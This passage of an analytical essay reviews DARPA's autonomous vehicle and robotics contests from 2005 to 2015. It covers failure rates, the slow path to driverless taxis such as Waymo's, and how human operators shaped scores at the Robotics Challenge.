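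Teams from two universities, an insurance company and a truck manufacturer all finished, using different sensors and different ways of preparing the route, so it is hard to dismiss Stanley's win as a fluke or a trick that suited one course. DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, told Scientific American that the aim was to "take the technical excuse off the table", and the five finishers did that. DARPA went further and wrote that the race showed "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cover rugged terrain at useful distances and speeds. The race did show that this was possible, but 18 vehicles broke down or got stuck, so it did not show that the armed forces could rely on the technology.

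Some of the technology soon had other uses. Oshkosh, the company behind TerraMax, put its system into a military cargo truck and demonstrated it in January 2006. Digital Auto Drive's two-man team had built a spinning sensor with 64 lasers and was looking for military customers. But the race had included nothing that moved unpredictably. When one robot caught up with another, DARPA stopped the slower one so that the faster could pass it as a stationary obstacle. Thrun and colleagues state that Stanley could not drive in traffic and that its software could not tell tall grass from rocks.

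## The Urban Challenge of 2007 and the wait for driverless taxis

DARPA's third contest, held on 3 November 2007, put driverless vehicles among moving traffic in the streets of a closed air force base at Victorville, California. Each vehicle had six hours to drive about 60 miles under Californian traffic law. DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, quoted in *DARPA announces semi-finalists in robot challenge*, wanted the vehicles to "perform as well as someone with a California Driver's License". Six of the eleven starters finished, and DARPA concluded that autonomous urban driving "could become a reality". The first taxi service open to the public with nobody at the wheel began almost 13 years later.

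### A town with traffic and no pedestrians

DARPA received 89 applications, visited 53 teams and invited 35 to an eight-day qualifying event. In one test area, vehicles had to merge into a circling stream of cars. Another had a long road with parked cars to avoid and a parking space to find, and the last had four-way stops and blocked roads. DARPA had planned to let 20 teams into the final but took only 11, mainly for safety.

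For the final, DARPA sent out 30 Ford Tauruses with safety cages and professional drivers. A chase car followed each robot, and the car's driver could pause or disable the robot by radio. About 150 officials judged the event using the California Driver Handbook, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007). Teams received a digital map of the roads shortly before race day but their list of checkpoints only five minutes before the start. The vehicles therefore had to choose their own routes, which the desert races had never required.

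Stanford's Junior crossed the finish line first, but Carnegie Mellon's Boss had started later and won the $2 million prize. Boss took 4 hours 10 minutes, about 19 minutes less than Junior. Virginia Tech's Odin came third. DARPA had also offered eleven teams up to $1 million each for development, so this was only partly a prize contest. Five of the six finishers were among those eleven teams.

The Urban Challenge course had no pedestrians or traffic lights. In *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) describe how they built the driverless car Boss, and note that the course also lacked the varied weather and dense traffic of a real city. Boss's software recognised an object as a vehicle only if it had recently moved in a lane or car park. It would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car.

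The contest also did not test driving on unmapped roads. DARPA gave every team a map showing the position of every road, the number of lanes and the parking spaces. Some teams refined it with aerial photographs, and Urmson and colleagues think Boss would probably have spent significant time off the road or in the wrong lane without the software that matched its position to its map. MIT's team relied more on its car's sensors. Leonard, How and colleagues, in *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle*, report that the car completed the long qualifying road without the team adding detail to the map. A refined map was therefore not essential in Victorville.

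Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, wrote in *Toward Robotic Cars* (2010) that both the desert and the urban contests were "far simpler than everyday driving". He called the vehicles "still far too unreliable for practical use" and noted that no DARPA contest had tested rare changes such as moved lanes and construction zones. Thrun was arguing for massive investment in robotic cars, so he had no obvious reason to understate their abilities.

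### How the vehicles failed

All five failures came in the first of the day's three missions. Oren (2007) reports in the eyewitness account *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* that officials removed AnnieWAY, a German entry, and the XAV-250, a Ford pickup, for moving too slowly and holding up traffic. TerraMax, which had finished the 2005 desert course, sat still for about twenty minutes during a parking task, then accelerated over a kerb towards one of the base's old shops before officials stopped it. The University of Central Florida's car drove into a carport. Caroline, from Braunschweig, retired after a collision with MIT's Talos.

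The pickup failed because one timer was set too long. McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008), in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications*, explain that the truck stopped at a junction because its software mistook a gutter or a rise in the road for a kerb. Normally it would have waited about 90 seconds and then ignored the kerb, but the team had lengthened the wait tenfold while working on another fault and forgotten to change it back. When they collected the truck, it had already found a valid path and was waiting for the timer to run out.

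*The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) lists seven collisions or near misses between robots, two of which involved contact. In the better-documented one, Cornell's Skynet had stalled at a junction, partly because its software detected obstacles that were not there. MIT's Talos pulled out to pass it, then cut back in just as Skynet crept forward at 1.5 metres a second. Talos's software treated anything slower than 3 metres a second as a fixed object, so it predicted no movement and braked too late. MIT had set this threshold high because, as Talos moved, a wall seen through a gap could look like an approaching car.

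A human driver would have expected an occupied car to move. Earlier in the day Skynet had stopped in the wrong lane, and one chase car driver drove onto the kerb rather than pass in front of it.

Boss made mistakes as well. It took two needless U-turns, which added 2 miles. It also misjudged the direction of an oncoming vehicle, swerved, and got stuck beside a concrete barrier for about a minute with its wheels turning. It got free only because its estimate of its own position happened to shift by 2 centimetres, and the software then calculated that there was room to move.

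Preparation for the tests may also have made weaknesses harder to see. McBride and colleagues learned from other teams that many had designed specifically for DARPA's site visit, often with vehicles, sensors or software that they did not intend to race. At least at the selection stage, these teams were treating the measure as the target. Urmson and colleagues warn that it is "too easy to 'teach to the test'", and tried to counter this by letting drivers behave as they liked around Boss during some of its trials.

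### Reliability from 2005 to 2007

Miles per failure barely changed between the second desert race and the Urban Challenge. Oren puts the average route at about 55 miles, so the six finishers drove roughly 330 miles in total. If the three missions were about equally long, the other five vehicles added at most 90 miles. With five failures, that is 66 to 84 miles per failure, compared with 62 in the desert race.

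Even this figure is generous, because Urmson and colleagues record that only three of the six finishers completed the course without human intervention. Counting each vehicle that needed help as one failure lowers the figure to between 41 and 53.

McBride and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method, calculating the failure rate from the share of vehicles that finished each race. Counting vehicles that had help as finishers, they found 0.012 failures per mile in 2005 and 0.010 in 2007. Their own team had already guessed from long test drives that its truck could go about 100 miles between significant failures.

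The vehicles had clearly improved, since driving among other cars is much harder than following a desert track. Miles per failure did not show this improvement because the task had also become harder. This is likely to happen in any series of contests, because organisers want a course that some entrants can finish and others cannot. If half the field finishes, the formula puts miles per failure at about 1.4 times the length of the course, however hard the course is.

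### Extending the desert curve

If miles per failure had kept doubling every four months after the desert races, robots would have matched human drivers in February 2010. McBride and colleagues cite official figures of about 3.0 trillion miles driven in the United States each year, and Thrun counts nearly 6 million traffic accidents, which works out to about one crash per 500,000 miles. Reaching that distance from 62 miles per failure takes 13 doublings, or 52 months.

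| Date | Projected miles per failure | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| October 2005 | 62 | The second desert race, where the projection starts |
| November 2007 | 4,700 | 66 to 84 miles per failure in the Urban Challenge |
| February 2010 | 500,000 | Google was testing cars with trained drivers at the wheel |
| October 2010 | 2 million | Google announced 140,000 miles, with some human help |
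| June 2012 | 65 million | Google's test cars still carried drivers |

The last projected figure is close to the average distance Americans drove per road death, which McBride and colleagues put at 68.8 million miles.

The projection had already failed its first check, in 2007. At 4,700 miles per failure, there would have been an 88 per cent chance that all eleven vehicles finished the Urban Challenge. The 2007 task was harder, but that doesn't make the projection reliable for public roads, which are harder still.

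The units also differ, because a failure in a contest is any event that ends a run, whereas the human figure counts crashes. Only one of the five failures in 2007 followed a collision with another vehicle. A person who waits too long at a junction does not appear in crash statistics, so this difference makes the robots look worse. Other differences make them look better. They drove slowly on closed roads in fine weather, and chase-car drivers could stop them before they hit anything, while the human figure includes snow, darkness and drunk drivers.

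Collisions allow a closer comparison. The robots had two contacts in 330 to 420 miles, or one every 165 to 210 miles. Both happened at low speed, and drivers often don't report such scrapes. But even if human drivers have a hundred minor scrapes for every crash in the statistics, the robots of 2007 still collided about 25 times as often per mile.

### From Google's project to a taxi service

Google began its self-driving project in 2009. Urmson, who had moved to Google from Carnegie Mellon, reported in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* that its cars had driven more than 700,000 miles autonomously on public roads by 2014. The cars used ideas from the contests, including detailed maps. The Urban Challenge had also been a public trial of Digital Auto Drive's spinning laser sensor, which Boss, Junior and Talos all carried.

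People who had built contest vehicles made fairly cautious forecasts. In 2008, McBride and colleagues, most of whom worked for Ford, rejected claims that fully autonomous production cars would arrive by 2015 and expected driver-assistance features to improve gradually. In October 2010 Thrun, by then the leader of Google's project, said deployment was more than eight years away, according to Robohub's *Google' self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010).

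Executives and politicians were bolder. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a driverless ride service by 2021, but Argo AI, the venture it backed to do this, closed in 2022. Britain's finance minister, Philip Hammond, wanted fully driverless cars on the country's roads by 2021. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla opened a small service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee riding in each car.

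Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. The next year Waymo started testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona. It opened its driverless service there to the general public in October 2020, ten years after Thrun predicted a wait of "more than eight years".

Thrun was less accurate about where driverless cars would start. He expected them first on highways, because these are "by far the easiest environments for robotic driving", and later in door-to-door taxis. Waymo started with door-to-door taxis and did not take the public onto freeways without a driver until November 2025. This is probably because, although a freeway has fewer difficult situations per mile, a mistake at 65 mph is far more dangerous.

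Growth after 2020 was slow at first and then fast. Early in 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas and a total of 127 million driverless miles. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. These services count as deployment by the definition used here, though only in chosen areas.

Waymo's crash record is good. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) examined the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles, up to October 2023. They found 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, which is less than half the rate they estimated for human drivers in the same areas. In a later study of 56.7 million miles (2025), they found about 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, though such crashes were so few that the true reduction could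 be much smaller. Kusano and several co-authors work for Waymo, but the crashes are on public record because American regulators require companies to report them. Deaths are harder to compare because human drivers average only about two per 127 million miles, so having none over that distance could be luck.

A rate of 2.1 crashes per million miles is one crash every 476,000 miles, close to the target of the failed projection. Waymo's cars reached it by about 2023, some 13 years later than projected. Starting from the 2005 desert figure, the miles between failures doubled every 17 months or so on average, not every four. That average mixes different tasks and kinds of failure, so it should not serve as a forecast either.

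### Why rare situations slow progress

An engineer can fix a fault only after it appears. A car that drives at 25 mph and fails every 62 miles reveals a fault about every two and a half hours. If the same car failed every 500,000 miles, it would have to drive day and night for more than two years to reveal the next one. Companies can shorten the wait with large fleets and simulations, but a simulation can only include situations that somebody has recorded or thought of.

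The remaining faults are also more varied. Suppose a car has ten common faults, each of which stops it once in 1,000 miles, and 10,000 rare ones, each of which stops it once in 10 million miles. It will fail about every 91 miles. Fixing the ten common faults raises that to 1,000 miles, an elevenfold gain. To reach 500,000 miles, the team must then remove all but 20 of the rare faults. The team can keep up the early rate of progress only through general improvements, such as better recognition of pedestrians, which can each remove thousands of rare faults.

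Proving that a car is safe takes a long time for the same reason. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car crashes less than once in 500,000 miles, a company needs about 1.5 million miles without a crash. To show with the same confidence that it causes less than one death in 68.8 million miles, the company needs more than 200 million miles without a death. Google's 700,000 miles of 2014 were too few to establish even the crash rate, and a human driver was there to prevent crashes.

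A driverless car can handle some rare situations by asking a person for help. Urmson and colleagues estimated that Boss might have called for help three times in its four-hour race and saved about 15 minutes. Waymo adopted this approach. Its cars can ask staff in a control centre for advice, but the staff do not normally steer, so this is not teleoperation. The approach can fail when many cars need help at once, a weakness that a count of miles per failure does not reveal. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars asked for confirmation that replies were delayed and cars stopped in the street. The formula for the chance of finishing assumes that failures are independent, but cars that share software can all fail on the same day.

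### Law and liability

Some commentators argue that the technology was ready long before 2020 and that law and liability held it back. The argument has some merit, since California did not allow tests without a driver on board until 2018. Public acceptance can also take a long time, even for a simple device that works. McBride and colleagues point out that the seat belt was patented in 1885, that carmakers took another 70 years to offer it as an option, and that Americans did not wear it in large numbers until laws in the mid-1980s required it.

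But the timing does not fit well with the idea that the law held driverless taxis back. Arizona put few legal obstacles in the way and had welcomed self-driving tests since 2015, yet Waymo kept drivers in its cars there until 2017 and did not open the driverless service to everyone until 2020. The Urban Challenge took place on a closed course, where traffic law could not have held the teams back, and only three of eleven vehicles finished unaided. In the year that the projection put robots level with people, Thrun wrote that every component had to become "orders of magnitude more reliable".

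Liability also depends heavily on how well the car drives. If a crash costs the operator $100,000 on average, a car that crashes once every 500,000 miles adds 20 cents to the cost of each mile, which a taxi firm can afford. A car that crashes once every 5,000 miles adds $20 a mile. A company that is unsure which kind of car it has will keep a driver in the seat, which looks to outsiders like legal caution.

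Legal and technical limits both helped halt the driverless service of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Then, having failed to detect that she was underneath it, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits, partly because officials said that Cruise had withheld information, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Law probably delayed the industry by some years in some places, but most of the delay came from the time needed to make the cars reliable and to prove it.

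### Whether the problem had "largely been met" in 2011

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's 2011 verdict was premature. In the extract WBUR published, they also write that Google's software probably had better awareness and reaction times than any human driver, and that its cars' only accident happened when someone rear-ended one at a traffic light. The cars had driven 140,000 miles, which was too little to support that comparison. At one crash per 500,000 miles, an average driver has about a 76 per cent chance of driving 140,000 miles without a crash, and Google's cars had a trained person ready to take over.

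The best figure available at the time was the 1,000 miles that Google's eight cars had driven without human intervention, which Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute also reported. Even if this is read generously as 1,000 miles per failure, human drivers went 500 times farther between crashes. Since the first desert race, the distance between failures had gone through about nine of the eighteen doublings needed to match human drivers. The challenge was at most half met, and the later doublings took longer.

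Whether the claim was wrong also depends on what the challenge was. If it was to show that software could handle a left turn against oncoming traffic, Google had good evidence by 2010. But Levy and Murnane, the economists whom Brynjolfsson and McAfee were answering, had asked whether computers could replace people in jobs such as truck driving, and no car in 2011 could work without a person on board. Waymo's cars now make such turns all day with nobody at the wheel, so Brynjolfsson and McAfee were right about the direction of progress but overestimated how much of the work had been done.

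### The military goal for 2015

The contests grew out of Congress's goal that a third of ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. Urmson recounts that the National Research Council advised in 2002 that this was out of reach and that the Department of Defense should pursue other strategies. When DARPA (2014) looked back on the first race ten years later, its military examples were an unmanned TerraMax that Oshkosh had developed for the Marine Corps and continuing work by TORC Robotics, a partner in Virginia Tech's team. The deadline passed without a driverless combat fleet in regular service, as the council had predicted.

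The contests were a poor test of readiness for war, partly because the organisers helped when equipment failed. Just before the Urban Challenge began, Boss's GPS receivers stopped working. The team suspected interference from a giant television screen near the start, and DARPA officials agreed to turn it off. An army whose vehicles depend on GPS has to expect an enemy to jam the signal.

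## The DARPA Robotics Challenge of 2012 to 2015

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and radiation made parts of it too dangerous for people to enter. The disaster led DARPA to open its next large robot contest, the Robotics Challenge, in 2012. DARPA wanted robots that could work in such places, using the doors, stairs, valves and tools already there.

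The vehicles in DARPA's earlier races had to drive themselves, but this contest allowed human operators to control the robots from a distance. DARPA hoped for what it called task-level autonomy, in which an operator gives a command such as "Open the door" and the robot works out how to find the handle and how hard to push. DARPA contrasted this with teleoperation, in which a person directs each movement.

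The contest had three rounds: a simulated one in June 2013, the Trials in Florida that December, and the Finals in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. DARPA paid many of the teams to develop their entries and lent six of the finalists an Atlas, a two-metre hydraulic humanoid built by Boston Dynamics. The winner, a team from the South Korean university KAIST, received no development money from DARPA.

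The simulated round showed how easily a team could score well without the skill that the score was meant to measure. Robots had to cross virtual mud, hills and rubble, and a run ended after three shocks of the kind a fall produces. TRACLabs, a Texas software company, found that its virtual Atlas could not cross this ground using the walking software supplied with it. According to TRACLabs' *A Coordinated Control Architecture for Disaster Response Robots* (2016), the team had its robot lie down, cross the mud in a kind of backstroke and hop over the rest like a frog. The team came fourth of 22 and won the use of a real Atlas. TRACLabs concedes that behaviour tailored to quirks of the simulator sometimes would not have worked at all on a real robot.

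### The course and the scoring

The Finals course had eight tasks:

1. Drive a small utility vehicle about 200 feet along a sand track, avoiding barriers.
2. Get out of the vehicle.
3. Open a door and go through it.
4. Turn a valve wheel one full turn.
5. Pick up a drill, switch it on and cut a marked circle out of plasterboard.
6. Do a "surprise" task, which was pulling down a lever on the first day and moving a magnetic plug between sockets on the second.
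7. Cross either a bed of tilted concrete blocks or a patch of loose debris.
8. Climb four steps.

Each task was worth one point, and a team had one hour for the whole course. Teams could make one run each day, and the better run counted. Ties went to the faster team. The top three teams won $2 million, $1 million and $500,000.

Robots could earn points even when they completed a task clumsily. A robot earned the point for leaving the vehicle once its whole body was inside a marked square, whether or not it was standing. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) reports that MIT's robot scored a point by falling across a line. Teams also had five minutes to modify the vehicle. The joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon (WPI-CMU) added a step, a wooden bar to lean on and a pedal extension, because its Atlas robot did not fit behind the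 steering wheel and had to drive from the passenger seat.

DARPA drew the surprise task from a handful of known possibilities and announced it the evening before, so it wasn't much of a surprise. It still exposed limits in the robots' performance, as the plug task took an average of 11 minutes 25 seconds, about twice as long as the lever task. When a robot dropped the plug, its team gave up, and observers saw no robot try to pick it up again.

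### Why the Trials and the Finals are not comparable

Almost every condition changed in the 18 months between the two events.

| Condition | Trials, December 2013 | Finals, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Eight separate tasks | One continuous course |
| Time | 30 minutes per task, four hours in all | One hour in all |
| Points | Up to 4 per task, 32 in all | 1 per task, 8 in all |
| Attempts | One at each task | Two runs, better one counts |
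| Falls | Safety ropes for most tasks; five-minute penalty for help | No ropes; ten-minute penalty for help |
| Power | Cable allowed | Battery on board |
| Link to operators | Switched every minute between 1 megabit and 100 kilobits a second | Wireless; full speed outdoors, mostly a trickle indoors |
| Changing the robot's hands | Allowed between tasks | Not allowed during a run |

KAIST tied for ninth place at the 2013 event with eight of the 32 available points, then won first prize at the 2015 event with a perfect score of eight.

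Converting the scores to percentages doesn't make the Trials and the Finals comparable, because the Finals had easier tasks but harder conditions. The Trials had three doors, one with a spring that pulled it shut. The Finals had a single door, which swung fully open on its own once it was ajar. The Finals also had one valve instead of three, four steps instead of a ladder, and no fire hose to connect. SCHAFT, the Japanese team that won the Trials with 27 points, had climbed the ladder there.

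Robohub compares the four teams that scored points for driving in 2013 with the 18 that attempted the drive in 2015. This would exaggerate the improvement even if the conditions had been the same, because it compares successes with attempts.

A team's rank is easier to interpret, since all teams at an event faced the same conditions. Seven of the top eight teams from the Trials came to the Finals, and they finished in nearly the same order relative to each other. MIT changed places with NASA's RoboSimian, and TRACLabs with WPI-CMU, with which it had tied at 11 points in 2013. The contests therefore measured something fairly stable about the teams. The main exception was KAIST, which rose from joint ninth to first. The eighth team, SCHAFT, had placed first in the Trials but withdrew after Google bought it.

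### Results and falls

| Team | Robot | Trials points (of 32) | Finals points (of 8) | Finals time (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | Humanoid that can kneel on wheels | 8 | 8 | 44:28 |
| IHMC | Atlas | 20 | 8 | 50:26 |
| Tartan Rescue | Ape-like, with tracks on its limbs | 18 | 8 | 55:15 |
| NimbRo Rescue | Four legs with wheels | New in 2015 | 7 | 34:00 |
| RoboSimian | Four limbs, partly wheeled | 14 | 7 | 47:59 |
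| MIT | Atlas | 16 | 7 | 50:25 |
| WPI-CMU | Atlas | 11 | 7 | 56:06 |

The other 16 teams scored six points or fewer, and four of them scored none. The average for all 23 was about four.

The scoring counted only each team's better run, which made the leaders look more consistent than they were. Three teams completed all eight tasks, but each did so on only one of the two days. Tartan Rescue, from Carnegie Mellon, succeeded on the first day, and KAIST and IHMC, a Florida research institute, succeeded on the second. These were the only perfect runs out of at most 46.

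WPI-CMU had the most consistent pair of runs, scoring 14 of the 16 points available over the two days. A robot that succeeds at each task seven times out of eight has about a one in three chance of completing all eight, if the tasks are independent. To complete the course nine times in ten, it would have to succeed at each task almost 99 times in 100. The threshold effect described earlier for miles therefore applies to tasks as well.

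Most people remembered the falls. One compilation of them had 1.4 million views within a month. IHMC's robot fell twice on the first day and again on the second, while celebrating after finishing. MIT's and TRACLabs' robots each fell while getting out of the vehicle. CHIMP, Tartan Rescue's robot, was the only one that got up by itself. Its designers had meant it to be too stable to fall, but it toppled in the doorway, where the slope of the ground changed by two or three degrees.

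Small differences of this kind caused a lot of trouble. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, gives several examples. KAIST had problems because the drill bit in Pomona was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. A Japanese team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell as it stepped off the concrete blocks. In an earlier DARPA project, Atkeson and several others had seen legged robots perform perfectly in the laboratory and then fail on a supposedly identical set-up at DARPA's test site. This strongly supports Müller's warning about transfer, because performance did not reliably carry over even to a copy of the same task.

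### Wheels at the knees

KAIST's robot, DRC-Hubo, could walk on two legs or kneel and roll on wheels. A walking humanoid has to keep balancing, but DRC-Hubo was statically stable when it knelt, so it would stay upright even if its motors stopped.

A research team led by the engineering company Boston Engineering observed the contest for DARPA and compared robots that could take a stable posture with robots that could not. Boston Engineering (2022) counts seven teams in the first group and 16 in the second. The stable robots took four of the top five places. They fell in 2.4 per cent of their attempts at moving around, compared with 10.3 per cent for the others, and never fell while using their hands. They failed in 2 per cent of their attempts at the door, compared with 20 per cent for the others.

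The researchers found many of these differences statistically significant, but their tests probably overstate the certainty. They treated each attempt as independent evidence, although the 105 attempts at moving around by stable robots came from at most seven machines. Two of the seven stable robots scored nothing.

The course also suited wheeled robots. DARPA had intended the debris task to test whether robots could clear a path with their arms, but the pieces were so light that heavy wheeled robots pushed through them. Pushing through took 4 minutes 47 seconds on average, while robots on legs needed 7 minutes 40 seconds to cross the concrete blocks. That difference of almost three minutes is about half of KAIST's winning margin over IHMC. KAIST complained that the debris was too easy, since it had prepared for the harder version.

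Wheels don't fully explain the results, however. IHMC's walking Atlas was faster than KAIST's robot at the wall, although KAIST was faster at the door. The team from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, also used a wheeled Hubo but scored six points in almost 58 minutes. Wheels probably helped KAIST win on a course with level floors and light debris, but walking robots might have had the advantage in a collapsed building.

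### What the operators did

The operators sat in garages away from the course and saw only what the robot's sensors sent them. Some teams used many more operators than others. The observers found no simple relation between the number of operators and a team's result, but they advised teams to use fewer people or give each one a separate job.

Atkeson and colleagues found that no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, and that the leading teams divided the work between operators and software in similar ways. Software kept the robot balanced, planned its steps and calculated how to move its joints. Operators found the objects, chose what to do next and corrected the plans. WPI-CMU's operators, for example, steered the vehicle while software held its speed steady.

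In the valve task, for example, the robot sent back camera images and a laser scan, which appeared on the operator's screen as a three-dimensional cloud of points. The operator placed a virtual model of the valve over the matching points. Software then planned an arm movement and played it on a virtual robot. If the movement looked right, the operator told the real robot to carry it out. People did more of the work on the concrete blocks. Every team that the observers studied on that task adjusted individual footsteps by hand.

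The method depended on teams knowing the task beforehand. They could build an accurate virtual valve because DARPA had told them what to expect. The robot did not need general knowledge of valves or the ability to determine how an unfamiliar one turned.

### How DARPA restricted the link

DARPA degraded communications to encourage supervised autonomy, according to the official account, *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov et al., 2018). If operators could not watch and steer continuously, the robots would have to do more on their own.

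Once a robot had gone through the door, its operators had a constant link that carried only 9,600 bits a second and a faster one that worked in one-second bursts, separated by blackouts of up to 30 seconds. The blackouts became shorter as the run went on and ended after 45 minutes, so a slow team had a better link for its last tasks. Communications were unrestricted outdoors, where robots drove, got out of the vehicle, opened the door and climbed the steps. These tasks were worth half the points.

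Even the slow link could carry enough data to keep a virtual robot moving on the operator's screen, inside the last laser scan received. The Atlas of 2015 had 30 joints. If the robot reports each joint's position as a 32-bit number, a complete posture takes 960 bits, so the link could carry about ten postures a second, ignoring overheads. Some interfaces added a "ghost" that showed where the robot had been when the scan was taken. If the software misjudged the robot's position, the picture became misleading, and some robots tried to turn the valve with a hand that was beside it.

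The fast link carried about 300 megabits in each burst. Even with the longest blackouts, it averaged almost 10 megabits a second, compared with about half a megabit a second at the Trials. Operators at the Finals could therefore receive far more data indoors than in 2013, but they had to wait for it during the blackouts.

Perhaps for this reason, the restrictions did not reward autonomy as DARPA had intended. Boston Engineering found little connection between how autonomous a robot was and how well it scored. Some successful teams adapted their methods to the limits on data, while others ignored them. The contest also measured how cleverly teams could design a control room. DARPA had some warning of this from the Trials, after which its programme manager, Gill Pratt, told Communications of the ACM that teams had coped with poor communications better than expected.

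### Two studies of why teams succeeded or failed

Atkeson and colleagues, who were members of WPI-CMU, asked the teams to explain in their own words what had gone wrong, and also checked videos of the runs. They had in mind a dispute about the two teams in which Carnegie Mellon had a part. The supposedly stable CHIMP had fallen while WPI-CMU's two-legged Atlas had not, and one explanation was that CHIMP's operators had hurried.

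The reports partly supported this. Atkeson and colleagues found no robot that fell because it was moving too fast, but hurrying led people to make mistakes. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error that caused a fall, a long delay or a failed task. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU also had software bugs that extensive testing had missed. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that better interaction between people and robots was the most cost-effective way to improve performance. They suggested the ideal interface might be a large green "go" button and an even larger red "stop" button.

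The evidence for operator error is fairly good, since teams had little reason to report mistakes they had not made. The claim about cost is weaker, because the survey did not compare the cost of better interfaces with that of better robots. Reporting was also voluntary, and the conclusion favours WPI-CMU's own strategy of going slowly.

Operators also prevented failures. *No Falls, No Resets* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues) describes how WPI-CMU's robot put a foot across two concrete blocks instead of on one. Its operators noticed, stopped it and worked out how to recover. On the second day, while the robot was cutting the wall, its forearm failed and the drill began to push it over backwards. Software detected the force and froze the robot before it fell, which gave the operators time to rescue it.

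For the other study, *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) watched all 23 robots on the course and sat in the control rooms of the 20 teams that allowed it. They split each task into smaller steps, recorded attempts, times and serious incidents, and compared these with each team's methods of control. Teams did better when they divided the work sensibly between operator and robot, and when they combined data from several sensors in one picture that the operator could view from different angles.

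The same researchers had studied the Trials, and they used what they learned there to predict the teams' scores at the Finals. Boston Engineering reports that 71 per cent of their predictions were within one point of the result, compared with 45 per cent of the teams' predictions of their own scores and 31 per cent of random guesses. These predictions are better evidence than an explanation produced afterwards, but they also drew on the robots' stability and the teams' training, so they do not isolate the effect of the interface. Of the specific techniques the researchers compared, only simulating a movement before carrying it out made a statistically significant difference. Well-trained teams that did this were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as teams that did not. With so few teams, the better ones may simply have been more likely to use this technique.

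### Whose score is it?

Seven teams at the Finals used an Atlas, and they scored 8, 7, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 0. Teams could choose different hands and add sensors, but their robots had the same maker, legs and main sensors. Most of the difference in scores must therefore have come from the software, the operators, the preparation and luck. Only some teams could make Atlas climb stairs and cut through a wall, so it is misleading to describe these as general abilities of the robot.

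A joint score is the right measure for some purposes. A fire brigade that buys a robot also has to provide operators, so it needs to know how well they perform together. But the operators in Pomona were mostly the engineers who had built the systems, and they had practised the tasks for months. DARPA had listed four abilities that a disaster robot would need, but the Finals did not test one of them, which was that people with little or no robotics training could operate it. A few runs with firefighters at the controls would have shown how much of each score depended on the experts.

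The joint score is much less informative as a measure of artificial intelligence. An operator who identifies the valve in an image has solved one of the hardest parts of the problem for the robot. Google's announcement of its driverless cars raised the same difficulty, but the trained driver in those cars mostly waited to intervene, whereas people took part in every task of the Robotics Challenge. The official results contain only points and minutes, but isolating the robot's contribution would require knowing how often the operators intervened and what they decided each time, or how far the robot could get with the communication link cut.

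DARPA had predicted that by the Finals, robots would be about as competent as a two-year-old child and would obey commands such as "Clear the debris in front of you". Atkeson and colleagues describe a higher standard, at which a robot told to turn valve 204 would find it on a map and choose a suitable method from a library of plans. They report that no robot worked at this level, and that most had a single plan for each task.

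### "A bust", or the start of an explosion

Erik Sofge gave the harshest assessment in his Popular Science article *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*. He compared the Finals with the eight tasks that DARPA had proposed in 2012 and found that only opening a door was unchanged. The original plan had robots breaking through a concrete wall, but in Pomona they cut a small hole in plasterboard. DARPA had also said that robots would have to get up by themselves after a fall, but at the Finals it let people lift them for a ten-minute penalty. The winner took 45 minutes to complete the course, and Sofge thought a kindergarten child could probably have done it in ten.

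Sofge was right that the tasks had shrunk, and that a robot which needs people to pick it up is little use where people cannot go. Atkeson and colleagues, who had reason to defend the event, agreed about the need for rescue. They thought that only CHIMP and their own robot, among those that attempted every task, might have survived both days without it, and that none could have coped with Fukushima. But Sofge gave little weight to the removal of the cables and ropes, which made the remaining tasks much harder.

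The software entrepreneur Brad Templeton, in *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at Darpa Robotics Challenge* (2015), saw the same weekend as progress. He admitted that people had made all the high-level decisions, and he thought even the slow link was too generous for a real test. But he pointed out that the robots had hung from ropes in 2013, and said that 18 months later they walked without them and needed less help. He is plainly right about the ropes. His claim that the robots needed less help is plausible but unmeasured, because nobody counted the operators' decisions at both events.

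Pratt (2015) made the largest claim in *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, which compared the state of the field with the period about half a billion years ago when animal life diversified rapidly. *Robotics: someone who ran DARPA's Robotics Challenge looks ahead* (2015) summarises the eight technical trends behind the forecast. Five are exponential growth in computing, storage or communications, and the others include better batteries and design tools. Pratt expected two newer technologies to build on these trends. Cloud robotics would let robots share what they learned over the internet, and deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, would let them generalise from experience.

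Pratt's forecast resembles the acceleration argument but is more careful than the chessboard version, because it did not treat faster computers as sufficient. According to the website Afflictor, it depended on first solving "generalizable knowledge representation", the problem of how to store knowledge in a form that robots can apply to new situations. The forecast is hard to prove wrong, however, because Pratt predicted what would happen once growth began in earnest without giving a firm date for when it would.

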